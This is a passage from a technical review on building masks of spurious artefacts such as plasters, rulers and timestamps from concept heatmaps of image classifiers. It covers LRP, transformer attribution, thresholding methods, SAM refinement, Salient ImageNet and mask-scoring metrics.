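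Propagating the relevance all the way back to the pixels avoids the coarse grid. It also keeps information that a layer map loses by summing over channels. At the top right of the example, the first channel contributes 0.8 and the second −1.2, but a layer map shows only their sum, −0.4. LRP propagates the two amounts back separately, so if the channels respond to different patterns, the 0.8 may end up on the edge of a plaster and the −1.2 on the skin next to it.

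Finer maps are not necessarily more complete, as the inserted microscope border showed. A coarse map can cover more of an object, although it will also extend past the object's outline.

### Directions trained on masks

A finer heatmap cannot correct a direction that represents the wrong concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), which uses a curved boundary instead of a single direction, includes maps for parts of birds, and some of the maps for "breast" highlight pixels elsewhere on the image. The same thing happened with models explicitly trained to recognise such parts. The paper suggests training the concept classifier on images in which the part is outlined.

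Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did something similar with their outline-trained probes, which learn from one label per position instead of the usual single yes-or-no label per image. To get these labels, they shrink each mask to the size of the layer's grid, then train the map to match it. A function converts each map value into a probability, and the loss penalises every position where that probability disagrees with the mask.

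Suppose the plaster in the example occupies only the bottom right. The four map values correspond to probabilities of 0.23, 0.40, 0.23 and 0.96. The probability at the plaster is already close to 1, so most of the remaining loss comes from the other three positions, especially the top right. Training an ordinary probe would not penalize these errors as long as the probe classified the whole image correctly.

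The two kinds of training favour different features. For cars, the outline-trained probes responded to shiny metal, while ordinary probes favoured wheels. Shiny metal is spread more evenly over the car's body, which is an advantage for a mask. But it also appears on other objects, which may be why the outline-trained probes were worse at deciding whether an image contained a car.

*ConEx* offers some evidence that outlines made by software can also help. When Elisha and colleagues replaced their directions with ones built from whole images, as in *Visual-TCAV*, the heatmaps became slightly worse at picking out the pixels that mattered to the classifier. They revealed pixels in order of importance and tracked the class probability, and the score fell from 59.2 to 57.0. This tests the final explanation of a class, not the location of a single concept, so it supports using outlines to make masks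 only indirectly.

The table compares the variants.

| Method | Source of the channel weights | Annotation of the concept | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pahde and colleagues | CAV | Yes-or-no labels | Pixels |
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, ordinary | Classifier weights | Yes-or-no labels | Layer grid |
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, outline-trained | Fit to masks | Masks | Layer grid |
| De Santis and colleagues | Difference of means | Example images | Layer grid |
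| Elisha and colleagues | Difference of means over segments | Automatic | Layer grid |
| Kuroki and Yamasaki | Gradient of a CLIP-based score | Automatic | Layer grid |

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. *Attention* combines information across patches by computing each patch's new list as a weighted sum of all the patches' lists, with weights computed from the image. LRP's basic rule is designed for fixed weights, so it does not specify how to divide relevance between the attention weights and the lists they multiply.

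Pahde and colleagues found no backpropagation method for transformers that they considered reliable, so they located artefacts by scoring groups of pixels. The SLIC algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into *superpixels*. SHAP, an attribution method from game theory, then estimates each superpixel's average effect on the bias score by adding it to many different combinations of the others. All pixels in a superpixel receive the same value.

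This method works with any network because it only needs the score, but it requires many runs per image. The researchers call it highly limiting because the colours in the image fix the possible outlines in advance. If a faint ink mark falls into the same superpixel as the surrounding skin, the heatmap cannot separate them, even if the transformer can distinguish them, so the mask has to include both or neither.

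Newer attribution methods have removed part of the reason for this workaround. AttnLRP adds propagation rules for attention. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, AttnLRP divides relevance between the attention weights and the values they multiply while preserving the total. Its rules cover plain transformers such as ViT-B/16, which Pahde and colleagues used.

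Other transformers merge patches or restrict attention to small windows, and AttnLRP has no rules for these operations. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report that relevance in five such networks either collapsed to zero or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still did well in tests of location, so looking at them did not reveal the error. This may do little harm to a mask, which needs only the location, but it is more serious when researchers want to know how much of a prediction depends on the artefact.

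*HiLRP* supplies the missing rules by reducing the operations to four basic types. It can also explain outputs other than class scores, including CLIP's similarity between an image and a text. That similarity compares a list of numbers from the image with one from the text, much as a bias score compares activations with a CAV. So there is no obvious mathematical obstacle to starting from a ∘ h in a transformer and carrying the relevance back to the pixels. Tests on ordinary objects do not show how accurate the masks of plasters or timestamps would be.

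A mask made from a sparse heatmap might have holes. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that AttnLRP tended to highlight a few patches instead of the entire object. When the researchers also traced relevance to the positional encodings, the numbers that represent each patch's position in a transformer, the map covered the whole snake, bird or shark.

One can also stop at the transformer's grid of patches. Kuroki and Yamasaki arranged the patches' activations in a grid and treated them like those of a convolutional layer. They counted a map as a hit if its overlap with the true mask was closer to an ideal map's than to a random one's. For whole objects in ImageNet photographs, 78% of the maps from ViT-B/16 and 74% of those from ResNet50 were hits. On a more varied set that included parts, colours and materials, the figures were only 19% and 15%.

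Elisha and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that transformer patches lack the direct correspondence with image positions that convolutional layers have, and they leave locating concepts in transformers as an open challenge. Superpixels are therefore no longer the only option, but no other method has clearly replaced them.

### Detection and use

A concept map shows only where a layer detects the feature, not whether the prediction depends on it, as the 2 by 2 example illustrates. Suppose the rest of the network computes the score for "benign" as half the total of channel 2 and ignores channel 1. The concept map still shows 3.2 at the bottom right, but the plaster's channel contributes nothing to the diagnosis. If the network also adds half the total of channel 1, the concept map stays the same, but the score rises by 2.5, of which 2 comes from the bottom right and 0.5 from the top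 right.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022) introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which can tell these cases apart because it starts from the class score and lets relevance through only one channel. In the first case, the heatmap for channel 1 would be blank. In the second, its values would add up to 2.5, the channel's contribution to the diagnosis.

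Such totals can correct a misleading impression from an ordinary heatmap. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the class heatmap mainly highlighted the head. Achtibat and colleagues added up the relevance for each channel and found that the most important feature was the dotted texture, mostly on the body.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance is a better indicator than activation of which channels a network uses. They switched off channels in a network that segments street scenes, starting with either the most relevant or the most active. Removing the most active channels changed the output much less. Some of them were evidently responding to things that had little to do with the object being segmented.

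CRP selects channels, and a CAV usually combines many. Dreyer and colleagues consider the extension to directions straightforward in principle. The methods that stop at the layer grid have each found their own way to measure use:

- *Visual-TCAV* estimates each activation's contribution to the class score and counts it in proportion to how well the channel matches the concept and how strongly the concept appears at that position. The result is one number per image.
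- *ConEx* makes a similar calculation with LRP but keeps the result as a map, which is bright only where the concept is present and the matching channels are relevant to the class.
- *CE-FAM* removes the channels most important to the concept and measures how far the class score falls.

All of these methods can attribute relevance to the wrong feature if a channel responds to more than one thing. For example, a channel that detects both plasters and round brown moles may be relevant to the diagnosis because of the moles. Multiplying by the concept map helps when the plaster and the mole are in different parts of the image, but not when they overlap. De Santis and colleagues also warn against adding up the contributions of related concepts, such as a car and its wheels, because this may count the same evidence twice.

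For making masks, the detection map is usually the better starting point. A training method that penalises the use of plasters needs the plaster's location in every image, including those where the lesion determined the prediction. A class-conditional map would be faint in those images. It should also fade as the correction succeeds, even though the plaster is still in the image. A plaster mask is also not tied to the network that produced it, and Pahde and colleagues point out that masks generated once can be used for all the models under study.

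## Turning a heatmap into a mask

Some applications can use a concept heatmap directly as a soft mask. To compute its penalty, for example, RRR multiplies the model's sensitivity at each pixel by the mask value and squares the result, which works for any mask value between zero and one. A pixel with a mask value of 0.5 adds a quarter as much as it would with a value of 1.

A soft mask doesn't need a threshold. *Early Timestep Zero-Shot Candidate Selection for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) keeps its graded maps because the best threshold differed from image to image. It squares the scores to sharpen the contrast, so 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09.

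Cutting an artefact out of a photograph requires deciding whether to keep each pixel. A plaster pasted with weights of 0.5 would be half transparent, and a classifier might not react to it as it would to a real one. In 2023, Pahde and colleagues converted heatmaps to binary masks before cropping out plasters, rulers and skin markers and pasting them onto clean test images. The usual form of IoU also needs binary masks because it compares two areas.

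### Otsu's method

In their 2025 framework, Pahde and colleagues suggest Otsu's method for choosing the threshold. The method tries every possible threshold on an image's scores and keeps the one that maximises

w₀ · w₁ · (μ₀ − μ₁)²

Here w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their mean scores. The squared difference is large when the two groups have very different mean scores. The product w₀ · w₁ is largest when the groups are equal in size and approaches zero when one group is tiny.

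Suppose a heatmap has eight pixels with scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 8 and 9.

| Threshold between | w₀ | w₁ | μ₀ | μ₁ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.00 | 3.67 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 6.33 | 7.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.83 | 8.50 | 11.0 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.86 | 9.00 | 5.6 |

The best threshold lies between 2 and 8, so the mask consists of the last two pixels. This threshold also minimizes the variance within the groups. The eight scores have a total variance of 11.4, of which 11.0 is between the two groups and 0.4 is within them.

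Nobody has to choose a threshold by hand. The scale of the heatmap doesn't matter either, so multiplying all eight scores by ten would give the same mask.

Otsu's method works best when the scores form two distinct groups. In many heatmaps, most pixels instead score near zero, with a long tail of higher scores. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compared Otsu's method with two fixed thresholds and a clustering algorithm on six benchmarks, and found it the most robust of the four. But the test used high-contrast masks drawn by image generators, and these are much easier to split in two than a typical heatmap.

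### Fixed thresholds

The simplest alternative is to look at some heatmaps and choose a threshold by eye. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and chose a threshold of 0.7 this way to compare the heatmaps with outlines of hair and faces. In other experiments, where they used thresholded heatmaps to help find and correct biases, the results varied little with the threshold. They recommend starting with 0.5.

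Attia and Mukherjee (2026) also found that the choice of threshold had only a modest effect. In *CAMEO*, they turn heatmaps into masks of skin lesions, then replace the skin around the lesions in the training images. In an earlier version of their method, raising the threshold from the 60th to the 80th percentile of the scores lowered accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds from 0.810 to 0.789.

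These experiments measured results after the masks had been used, and those results may change little even when a mask gets noticeably worse. The threshold matters more when the outline itself is the goal. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) found that a threshold at 45% of the maximum score located an object well in radar images. At 30%, the box around the object included too much background, and thresholds above 45% covered only part of the object. The best value also differed considerably between images. In *Morphology-Enhanced CAM-Guided SAM for weakly supervised Breast Lesion Segmentation* (2023), Grad-CAM, one of five heatmap methods, failed to segment the lesions at all when the threshold on a greyscale map was raised from 200 to 210.

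*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) found that the best heatmap thresholds differed vastly across datasets and architectures. One heatmap method may therefore look better than another at the same threshold only because its scores are more spread out.

Choosing a threshold for each image helps, but the average gain can be small. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (2023) replaced a global threshold with image-specific ones for five methods on photographs of everyday objects. Mean IoU rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

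Some image-specific thresholds can't be used to make a new mask, of a plaster for example, because choosing the threshold requires a reference mask. For each tumour image, *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) tries percentiles from 70 to 97 and keeps the one that best matches the reference mask. This measures how good a mask the heatmap could give with an ideal threshold.

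### Missing, tiny and scattered artefacts

The two approaches fail in different situations. The table shows four invented heatmaps of 1,000 pixels each. Ordinary skin scores 0, the lesion scores 2, and plasters score 5 or 9.

| Image | Pixels at each score | Plaster pixels | Marked by Otsu's method | Marked at 70% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plaster | 600 at 0, 300 at 2, 100 at 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
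| No plaster | 600 at 0, 400 at 2 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Tiny plaster | 600 at 0, 390 at 2, 10 at 9 | 10 | 400 | 10 |
| Two unequal plasters | 600 at 0, 300 at 2, 50 at 5, 50 at 9 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

When an image has no plaster, both methods mark the entire lesion. Otsu's method always splits the pixels into two groups, and a threshold relative to the maximum always leaves at least the brightest pixel. A percentile threshold has the same problem, because the 60th percentile marks about 40% of the image whatever it contains. Only a threshold at an absolute score can return an empty mask. A threshold of 4 would be right for all four images, but it requires heatmaps with comparable scales, such as those from *Visual-TCAV*.

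Computing masks only for images labelled as containing the artefact largely avoids the problem, but an image wrongly labelled as having a plaster will still get a mask.

Otsu's method groups the tiny plaster with the lesion because a group of 10 pixels has so little weight. The correct threshold, which separates the two, scores only 0.7, compared with 1.1 for the one that groups them. If the plaster covered 30 pixels and the lesion 370, the correct threshold would score higher.

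*Segment What It Can Draw* (2026) addresses this problem for small skin lesions with a version of Otsu's method that finds two thresholds and sorts the pixels into three levels. If the top level is clearly separated from the rest, only that level becomes the mask. Otherwise, the method uses a single threshold. It sets the cutoff for clear separation by applying Otsu's method to the separation scores of a whole collection of images.

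On the image with the tiny plaster, the three levels would be 0, 2 and 9, and the mask would be correct. But on the image with two plasters, the three-level version would group the fainter plaster with the lesion. If the top level passed the separation test, the mask would miss half of the plaster pixels.

When an artefact appears in several places, the number of separate regions can help choose the threshold. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) does this for chip defects by lowering the threshold step by step and counting the connected regions in each mask. The count stays stable, then fluctuates rapidly as noise from normal areas crosses the threshold. The method picks the lowest threshold in the stable range, which gives the most inclusive mask before the noise appears. This might suit the scattered tick marks of a ruler, provided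 they are all about equally bright.

### Smoothing and filling

A thresholded heatmap often has specks and holes, so many methods clean it up afterwards. Attia and Mukherjee use a fairly long sequence for their lesion masks, on images of 380 by 380 pixels:

1. Remove everything in the outer margin of the image.
2. Apply an *opening* with a 3 by 3 square, which deletes any part of the mask too thin to contain the square.
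3. Apply a *closing* with a 15 by 15 square, which fills small holes and narrow gaps.
4. Keep only the largest connected region.
5. Apply a *dilation* with an 11 by 11 square, which extends the mask by five pixels on every side.

These steps suit a compact lesion near the centre of the image, but several would damage an artefact mask. Removing the margin would delete timestamps and many plasters. Opening would erase hairs and thin tick marks, while closing could merge thicker tick marks into a solid strip. That strip is useful for painting over a ruler, but using it to paste the ruler elsewhere would also copy whatever lies between the marks.

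Methods that locate single objects commonly keep only the largest region. *Region-CAM* (2025), for example, thresholds at 35% of the maximum and draws a box around the largest region. In an image with two plasters, this step would discard one of them. Deleting only regions below a minimum size would be safer for artefacts, although it could still remove small ink dots.

Smoothing the heatmap before thresholding has a similar effect on thin structures. Suppose a hair one pixel wide scores 9 and its surroundings score 0. Replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood lowers the hair's score to 3, so a threshold of 5 would miss it completely. The interior of a large plaster that also scored 9 would keep its score. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) also reports that smoothing a mask shrinks the effective area of small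 objects. It smooths mainly because the results look more coherent, since the measured differences were small.

None of these steps can correct a heatmap that highlights the wrong thing. Attia and Mukherjee's heatmaps often highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner, so they set all scores in that corner to zero before thresholding to keep the ruler out of the lesion mask. If the mask is meant to mark a plaster, a heatmap that strongly highlights the lesion would add the lesion to the mask, and most forms of clean-up would not remove it.

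### Refining the outline with a segmentation model

Thresholding can only follow the contours of the heatmap, which may be too coarse or fragmented to match the artefact's edges. A segmentation model such as Segment Anything (SAM) can find these edges in the photograph. The heatmap can supply a *prompt*, such as a point or a box, and SAM returns the outline of the object there.

SAM's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Attia and Mukherjee cite results in which a version of SAM trained on skin lesions reached a mean IoU of 0.785 when given a box around the lesion, but only about 0.16 without one.

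The most detailed example of refining explanations this way comes from Tan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-Sode*, who studied a detector for tiny bacteria photographed against electronic circuits. One attribution method, Integrated Gradients, produced scattered dots. Another, Grad-CAM, highlighted almost the whole box around each bacterium. To clean up these heatmaps, they proceed as follows:

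1. They select high-scoring points from the heatmap.
2. They give each point to SAM 3, together with the detector's box, and get an outline.
3. They repeat this on ten random crops around the bacterium and keep only the area that all ten outlines share.
4. They score the resulting mask on how well it fits the annotated box, and on how much its brightness differs from the rest of that box.
5. They keep the original point only if its mask does well enough on both scores.

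The masks thus only filter the heatmap. Someone making a bias mask would want the mask, so they could stop after the third step. They would also need a substitute for the detector's box, perhaps a box around the thresholded heatmap. The two scores are harder to adapt because they rely on boxes that annotators drew. Tan and colleagues show examples of cleaner heatmaps but do not measure how often the cleaning helps.

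*Attention-Guided Integration of CLIP and SAM for Precise Object Masking* (2025) found that SAM did better when prompted with several points than with one, since one point can leave it unclear which object is meant. Sampling three points from a small region worked poorly when the heatmap covered only a small part of the object. *CR-Seg* (2026) adds negative points, which mark places outside the object. When masking a plaster, these could go on the lesion.

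A segmentation model can assign high confidence to a wrong mask. In *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025), SAM 2 often returned high-confidence masks of irrelevant things, such as walls, when prompted with points from attention maps. In a skin image, a point just outside a plaster might produce a mask of the surrounding skin.

Even a perfect outline of an object contains less information about the classifier than its heatmap does. If the classifier reacts only to a ruler's tick marks, a segmentation model may still return the whole ruler. The same could happen with the inserted microscope border. Attia and Mukherjee prefer masks made from the classifier's own heatmaps because they show what the classifier uses.

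Whether this loss matters depends on the purpose of the mask. A mask of the complete object with clean edges is better for cutting out a ruler or painting over it. The extra pixels should also do little harm in RRR, because the penalty is close to zero wherever the classifier is already insensitive. But clean outlines are not necessarily the best training signal. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), masks learned for the task worked better than SAM's. The unrefined heatmap is better for studying what the network has detected.

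No published work appears to have tested this kind of refinement on plasters, rulers or other artefacts. Marani and colleagues did something similar, but they prompted SAM with text, rather than points from a heatmap, to outline hair and faces. SAM 3 also accepts text, so a researcher who knows that the artefact is a ruler could ask for rulers. Heatmap prompts would be more useful for features that are hard to name, but some of these, such as faint ink or reflections, are also hard to outline because they lack clear edges.

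## Masks from single neurons: Salient ImageNet

Fitting a CAV, which combines many neurons, requires images already known to contain the feature. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) avoids this requirement by using single neurons as feature detectors. Singla and Feizi paid workers to identify what each neuron responds to, then used the neuron's activations as masks on many images that nobody had inspected. The resulting dataset is the largest attempt to annotate spurious regions using a network's internal activations. It covers ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its spurious features are mostly backgrounds and accompanying objects, not artefacts. In the class "Band Aid", for example, the plaster is the object and the fingers are the spurious feature.

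### Choosing and labelling the neurons

The neurons come from a ResNet-50 that underwent *adversarial training*, in which an algorithm slightly alters each image to confuse the network as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Researchers call such a network *robust*. Its neurons often respond to patterns that people can recognise. Changing an image to excite one of these neurons produces visible changes, whereas in an ordinary network this mostly produces noise.

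The last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of their activations plus an offset. Singla and Feizi define the importance of neuron j for class i as

importance = w_ij · (mean activation of j)

where w_ij is the weight from the neuron to the class, and the mean runs over the training images that the network assigns to that class. A neuron with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.0 to the average score, so it ranks above one with a mean activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1. They keep the top five neurons for each class. An earlier method had ranked neurons by how well they predicted the network's mistakes, but that can miss a spurious feature that helps the network get every image right.

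Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then label each pair of a class and a neuron:

1. They see the five images of the predicted class that activate the neuron most.
2. Each image comes with a heatmap of the neuron and an amplified version, which an algorithm has altered to excite the neuron further.
3. A second panel describes the class with a definition, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs.
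4. The workers decide whether the highlighted region belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background, and give a reason.
5. Five workers judge each pair. If at least three choose the main object, the neuron is *core* for that class. Otherwise it is *spurious*.

Singla and Feizi first described a spurious feature to workers as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog. Singla and Feizi therefore asked workers whether the feature is part of the object instead.

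### From one neuron to many masks

Each neuron in the last hidden layer is the average of one channel over a 7 by 7 grid. To make a soft mask, Singla and Feizi rescale the grid's values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. They call the result a *neural activation map*, which is a layer map for one neuron.

For each pair of a class and a neuron, Salient ImageNet took the 65 images with the highest activations, out of about 1,300 training images in the class, and used the neuron's maps as masks for all of them. The workers who labeled the pair had seen only five images, so a second group checked whether the label still applied by comparing the heatmaps of the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked images among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs (95%), most workers said that both sets highlighted the same thing.

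*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and the masks to the top 260 images per pair.

| | First version | ImageNet-wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Class-neuron pairs | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Core pairs | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious neuron | 93 | 357 |
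| Classes with five spurious neurons | 3 | 15 |
| Images per pair covered by the check | 65 | 260 |
| Spurious pairs that passed | 95% | 86.83% |
| Core pairs that passed | Not checked | 96.48% |

The first version contains 52,521 images in 232 classes. Singla and Feizi chose the classes on which two networks did especially well or especially badly, so they are not a random sample. In three classes ("space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt"), the workers judged all five neurons spurious.

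Workers received $0.10 per task and earned about $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds per judgement and roughly 310 hours for all 25,000. Outlining the same regions by hand would take more than 28,000 hours, at 79 seconds per outline and 260 images for each of the 5,000 pairs. The pairs that passed the check supply 1,096,160 core masks but only about 142,000 spurious ones.

### Why spurious masks validate less well

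One likely reason is that the object appears in nearly every image of its class, while a spurious feature does not. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a clearly visible bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs and part of one in another 15%. The class has 1,300 images, so 195 clearly show a feeder. Even if a neuron detected feeders perfectly, at least 65 of its top 260 images would show only part of a feeder or none.

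The rescaling makes this worse, because even an image without the feature gets a mask with a maximum of 1. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) warn that the maps may be unreliable outside the top 20% of a class's images, and the figure of 260 comes from that cutoff.

The drop from 95% to 86.83% fits this explanation, but the two checks also differed in other ways. The second covered more classes and showed workers 15 heatmaps instead of 10. It may also have had a stricter pass mark, since the main text of the 2022 paper describes a majority vote but an appendix requires four of the five workers to agree. Backgrounds may also be harder to judge, because patches of water or foliage can vary more in appearance than the shape of a bird's head does.

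A pass means only that the heatmaps seem to highlight the same thing from image to image. The workers did not check whether a map covered the whole feature or stayed within its edges, and there were no reference masks to compare it with. Singla and Feizi note that a mask may not cover its feature completely.

### When the map covers the object too

In one example, a neuron's heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. The amplified image showed that the neuron was responding to the wires, so a worker could correctly label the neuron as spurious. But the mask comes from the heatmap, which still includes the cougar. Training a classifier with RRR using this mask would penalise attention to the cougar as well as the wires.

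This overlap is hard to avoid on such a coarse grid. A thin wire next to an animal will often share a cell with the animal.

The amplified images may also have done little to prevent labeling errors. When workers explained their answers in the first study, they used the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times, partly because the instructions told them to use the amplified images only when the heatmap was unclear. Workers could still disagree about unclear cases. For one neuron for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, three workers chose the mountains behind the animal and two chose the animal itself. One of those two said that the focus was on its leg and head. The neuron counts as spurious, but its masks may well include parts of the goat.

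Because of the overlap, Singla and colleagues stopped using the spurious masks in their own 2022 tests of classifiers. Instead, they merged the core maps of each image, enlarged the result and treated everything outside it as non-core. They did this by dilating the mask 15 times with a 5 by 5 square, which extends it by 30 pixels on every side, about the width of one grid cell. *Core Risk Minimization*, the training method in the same paper, also uses the core masks, but without enlarging them.

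An inverted object mask no longer identifies a particular spurious feature, because it marks water, sky and bystanders without distinguishing between them. It can also miss features that touch the object. For example, fingers holding a plaster would probably fall within the extra 30 pixels and count as part of the plaster.

### One neuron per concept

The method works best if each important concept has its own neuron, but several neurons may respond to the same thing. Neuhaus and colleagues examined the top five neurons for every class and found that three of the neurons for "badger" had exactly the same five most activating images. Four of the neurons for "groom" were nearly identical, yet the workers had labelled three as spurious and one as core. Three of these four labels were decided by votes of 3 to 2.

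Duplicates waste places among the top five, and other features drop out. None of the five neurons for "hummingbird" captured the bird feeder.

Ranking by the mean also favours common features. Suppose one neuron contributes 1 to the class score in every image, and another contributes 4 in the 15% of images with a feeder and nothing in the rest. The second neuron's mean is only 0.6, so it ranks lower even though it dominates the score whenever a feeder appears. Its variance is about 2, while the first neuron's is zero.

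For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues therefore record every neuron's contribution to the score in every training image, then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these contributions vary most. The directions are perpendicular, which discourages duplicates, and each can combine many neurons, as a CAV does. For each direction, an algorithm starts from a plain grey image and changes it to increase that direction's contribution to the class score. The researchers inspect the ten directions whose generated images the network most confidently assigns to the class. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder alone can probably trigger the prediction.

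Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 spurious features in 233 classes, fewer than the 630 in Salient ImageNet, but their criteria were stricter and two people had to agree on each feature. They then built Spurious ImageNet, a collection of photographs that show a spurious feature without the object, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of these classes. Not all of that difference comes from Salient ImageNet's use of single neurons, because Neuhaus and colleagues also used a different robust network and inspected ten candidates per class instead of five.

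Some neurons also matter to several classes, which is unavoidable with 5,000 class-neuron pairs and 2,048 neurons. This is harmless when the neuron responds to the same pattern in each class. One neuron appears to detect mountains, which are spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano" and "valley". The dataset handles this correctly because it labels each pair separately. But Neuhaus and colleagues observe that the images for a shared neuron can differ greatly between classes, and its meaning then has to be worked out for each class.

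### A robust network as a stand-in

The network that supplied the neurons classifies 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for one ordinary ResNet-50, so few people would deploy it. The masks from its neurons are useful for other classifiers only if those classifiers rely on similar features.

Wang and colleagues tested 89 models to see whether spurious features chosen using one network also affect others. For each class with a spurious neuron, they ranked the test images by how strongly they activated the spurious neurons, then compared each model's accuracy on the top ten and bottom ten images. All the models did worse overall on the bottom ten. They also tended to have larger drops in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This supports using one network to choose the features, though it does not show that the other models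 respond to the same pixels. Images without the usual surroundings might also be harder for unrelated reasons.

The photographs in Spurious ImageNet provide a more direct test. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how often a model gives a class a higher probability on a real image of that class than on a photograph showing only the spurious feature. A model that ignores the feature should score close to 1. The robust network behind Salient ImageNet scored 0.651 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851. The features carry over to the ordinary network, but it depends on them less. Part of the gap may exist because the photographs were found with the help of a similar robust network.

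Adversarial training itself may also contribute. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in a simple linear model that the type of adversarial training used here increases reliance on spurious features. Wang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable when searching for such features, because the network is more likely to overlook core features than spurious ones. It is more of a problem for anyone who uses a neuron's rank to estimate how much another classifier uses the feature.

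### Use since 2022

Later work has used the labels as well as the masks. *Spuriosity Rankings* uses the 630 spurious pairs to sort images, which requires only each neuron's activation. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe what neurons detect, compares its descriptions with the dataset's core and spurious features in six classes.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the masks only as a starting point. It thresholds each one at its 90th percentile to search for regions that lower the score of the correct class. It then turns the workers' written descriptions into text prompts, locates the features again and keeps regions that agree closely enough with the original masks. Locating the features again could correct some of the coarse outlines, and it is possible only because Singla and Feizi asked the workers to explain their answers.

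Other researchers have moved to newer datasets. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious cues in models that process both images and text, uses Hard ImageNet and the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. Hard ImageNet provides segmentation masks of the objects in 15 classes with strong spurious features, while Spurious ImageNet consists of whole photographs. Unlike Salient ImageNet, neither provides masks of the spurious features themselves.

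A neuron's map is less necessary when the spurious feature is known in advance. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) gets its background masks for Waterbirds by inverting the bird's outline, and for another benchmark it uses outlines from existing detection and segmentation models.

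## Scoring computed masks against reference masks

Measuring how much of a feature a mask covers, and how far it extends into the surroundings, requires a reference mask and a score for how well the computed mask matches it. Looking at heatmaps, as the Salient ImageNet workers did, does not provide these measurements.

### Two scores and what they ignore

*Intersection over union* (IoU), or the Jaccard index, compares two binary masks. If M is the set of pixels in the computed mask and R the set in the reference mask, then

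IoU = |M ∩ R| / |M ∪ R|

Intersection over union divides the area the two masks share by the total area they cover together. Identical masks score 1, and masks that do not overlap score 0.

*Artefact relevance* needs no threshold because it uses the heatmap directly:

artefact relevance = relevance inside R / relevance in the whole image

The table shows both scores for hypothetical masks of a plaster that covers 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image. Each heatmap gives the same relevance to every marked pixel and none to the others.

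| Marked pixels | IoU | Artefact relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The plaster and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the plaster | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The plaster and 100 pixels of skin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One pixel of the plaster | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| The whole image | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Artefact relevance ignores artefact pixels that the heatmap misses, so a heatmap that marks only one pixel gets a perfect score if that pixel is in the artefact. IoU counts missing pixels but doesn't distinguish them from surplus ones. A mask covering half a plaster and a mask covering the whole plaster plus an equal area of skin both score 0.50. But a training penalty based on the first mask doesn't penalise the network for using the other half of the plaster, while one based on the second may penalise it for using the lesion.

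IoU also ignores how relevance varies within the heatmap. Suppose the 1,000 pixels of a timestamp each have a relevance of 10 and the other 49,000 pixels of the image each have a relevance of 0.3. Otsu's method separates the two groups perfectly, so the IoU is 1. But relevance adds up to 14,700 in the background and 10,000 in the timestamp, so artefact relevance is 0.40 and the heatmap makes a rather poor soft mask.

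Negative relevance can make the share meaningless. The 2 by 2 concept map in the earlier example had values of −1.2, −0.4, −1.2 and 3.2, which add up to 0.4, so a plaster at the bottom right would hold 3.2 / 0.4 = 800% of the relevance. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoid this by counting only positive values, which would give 100% here.

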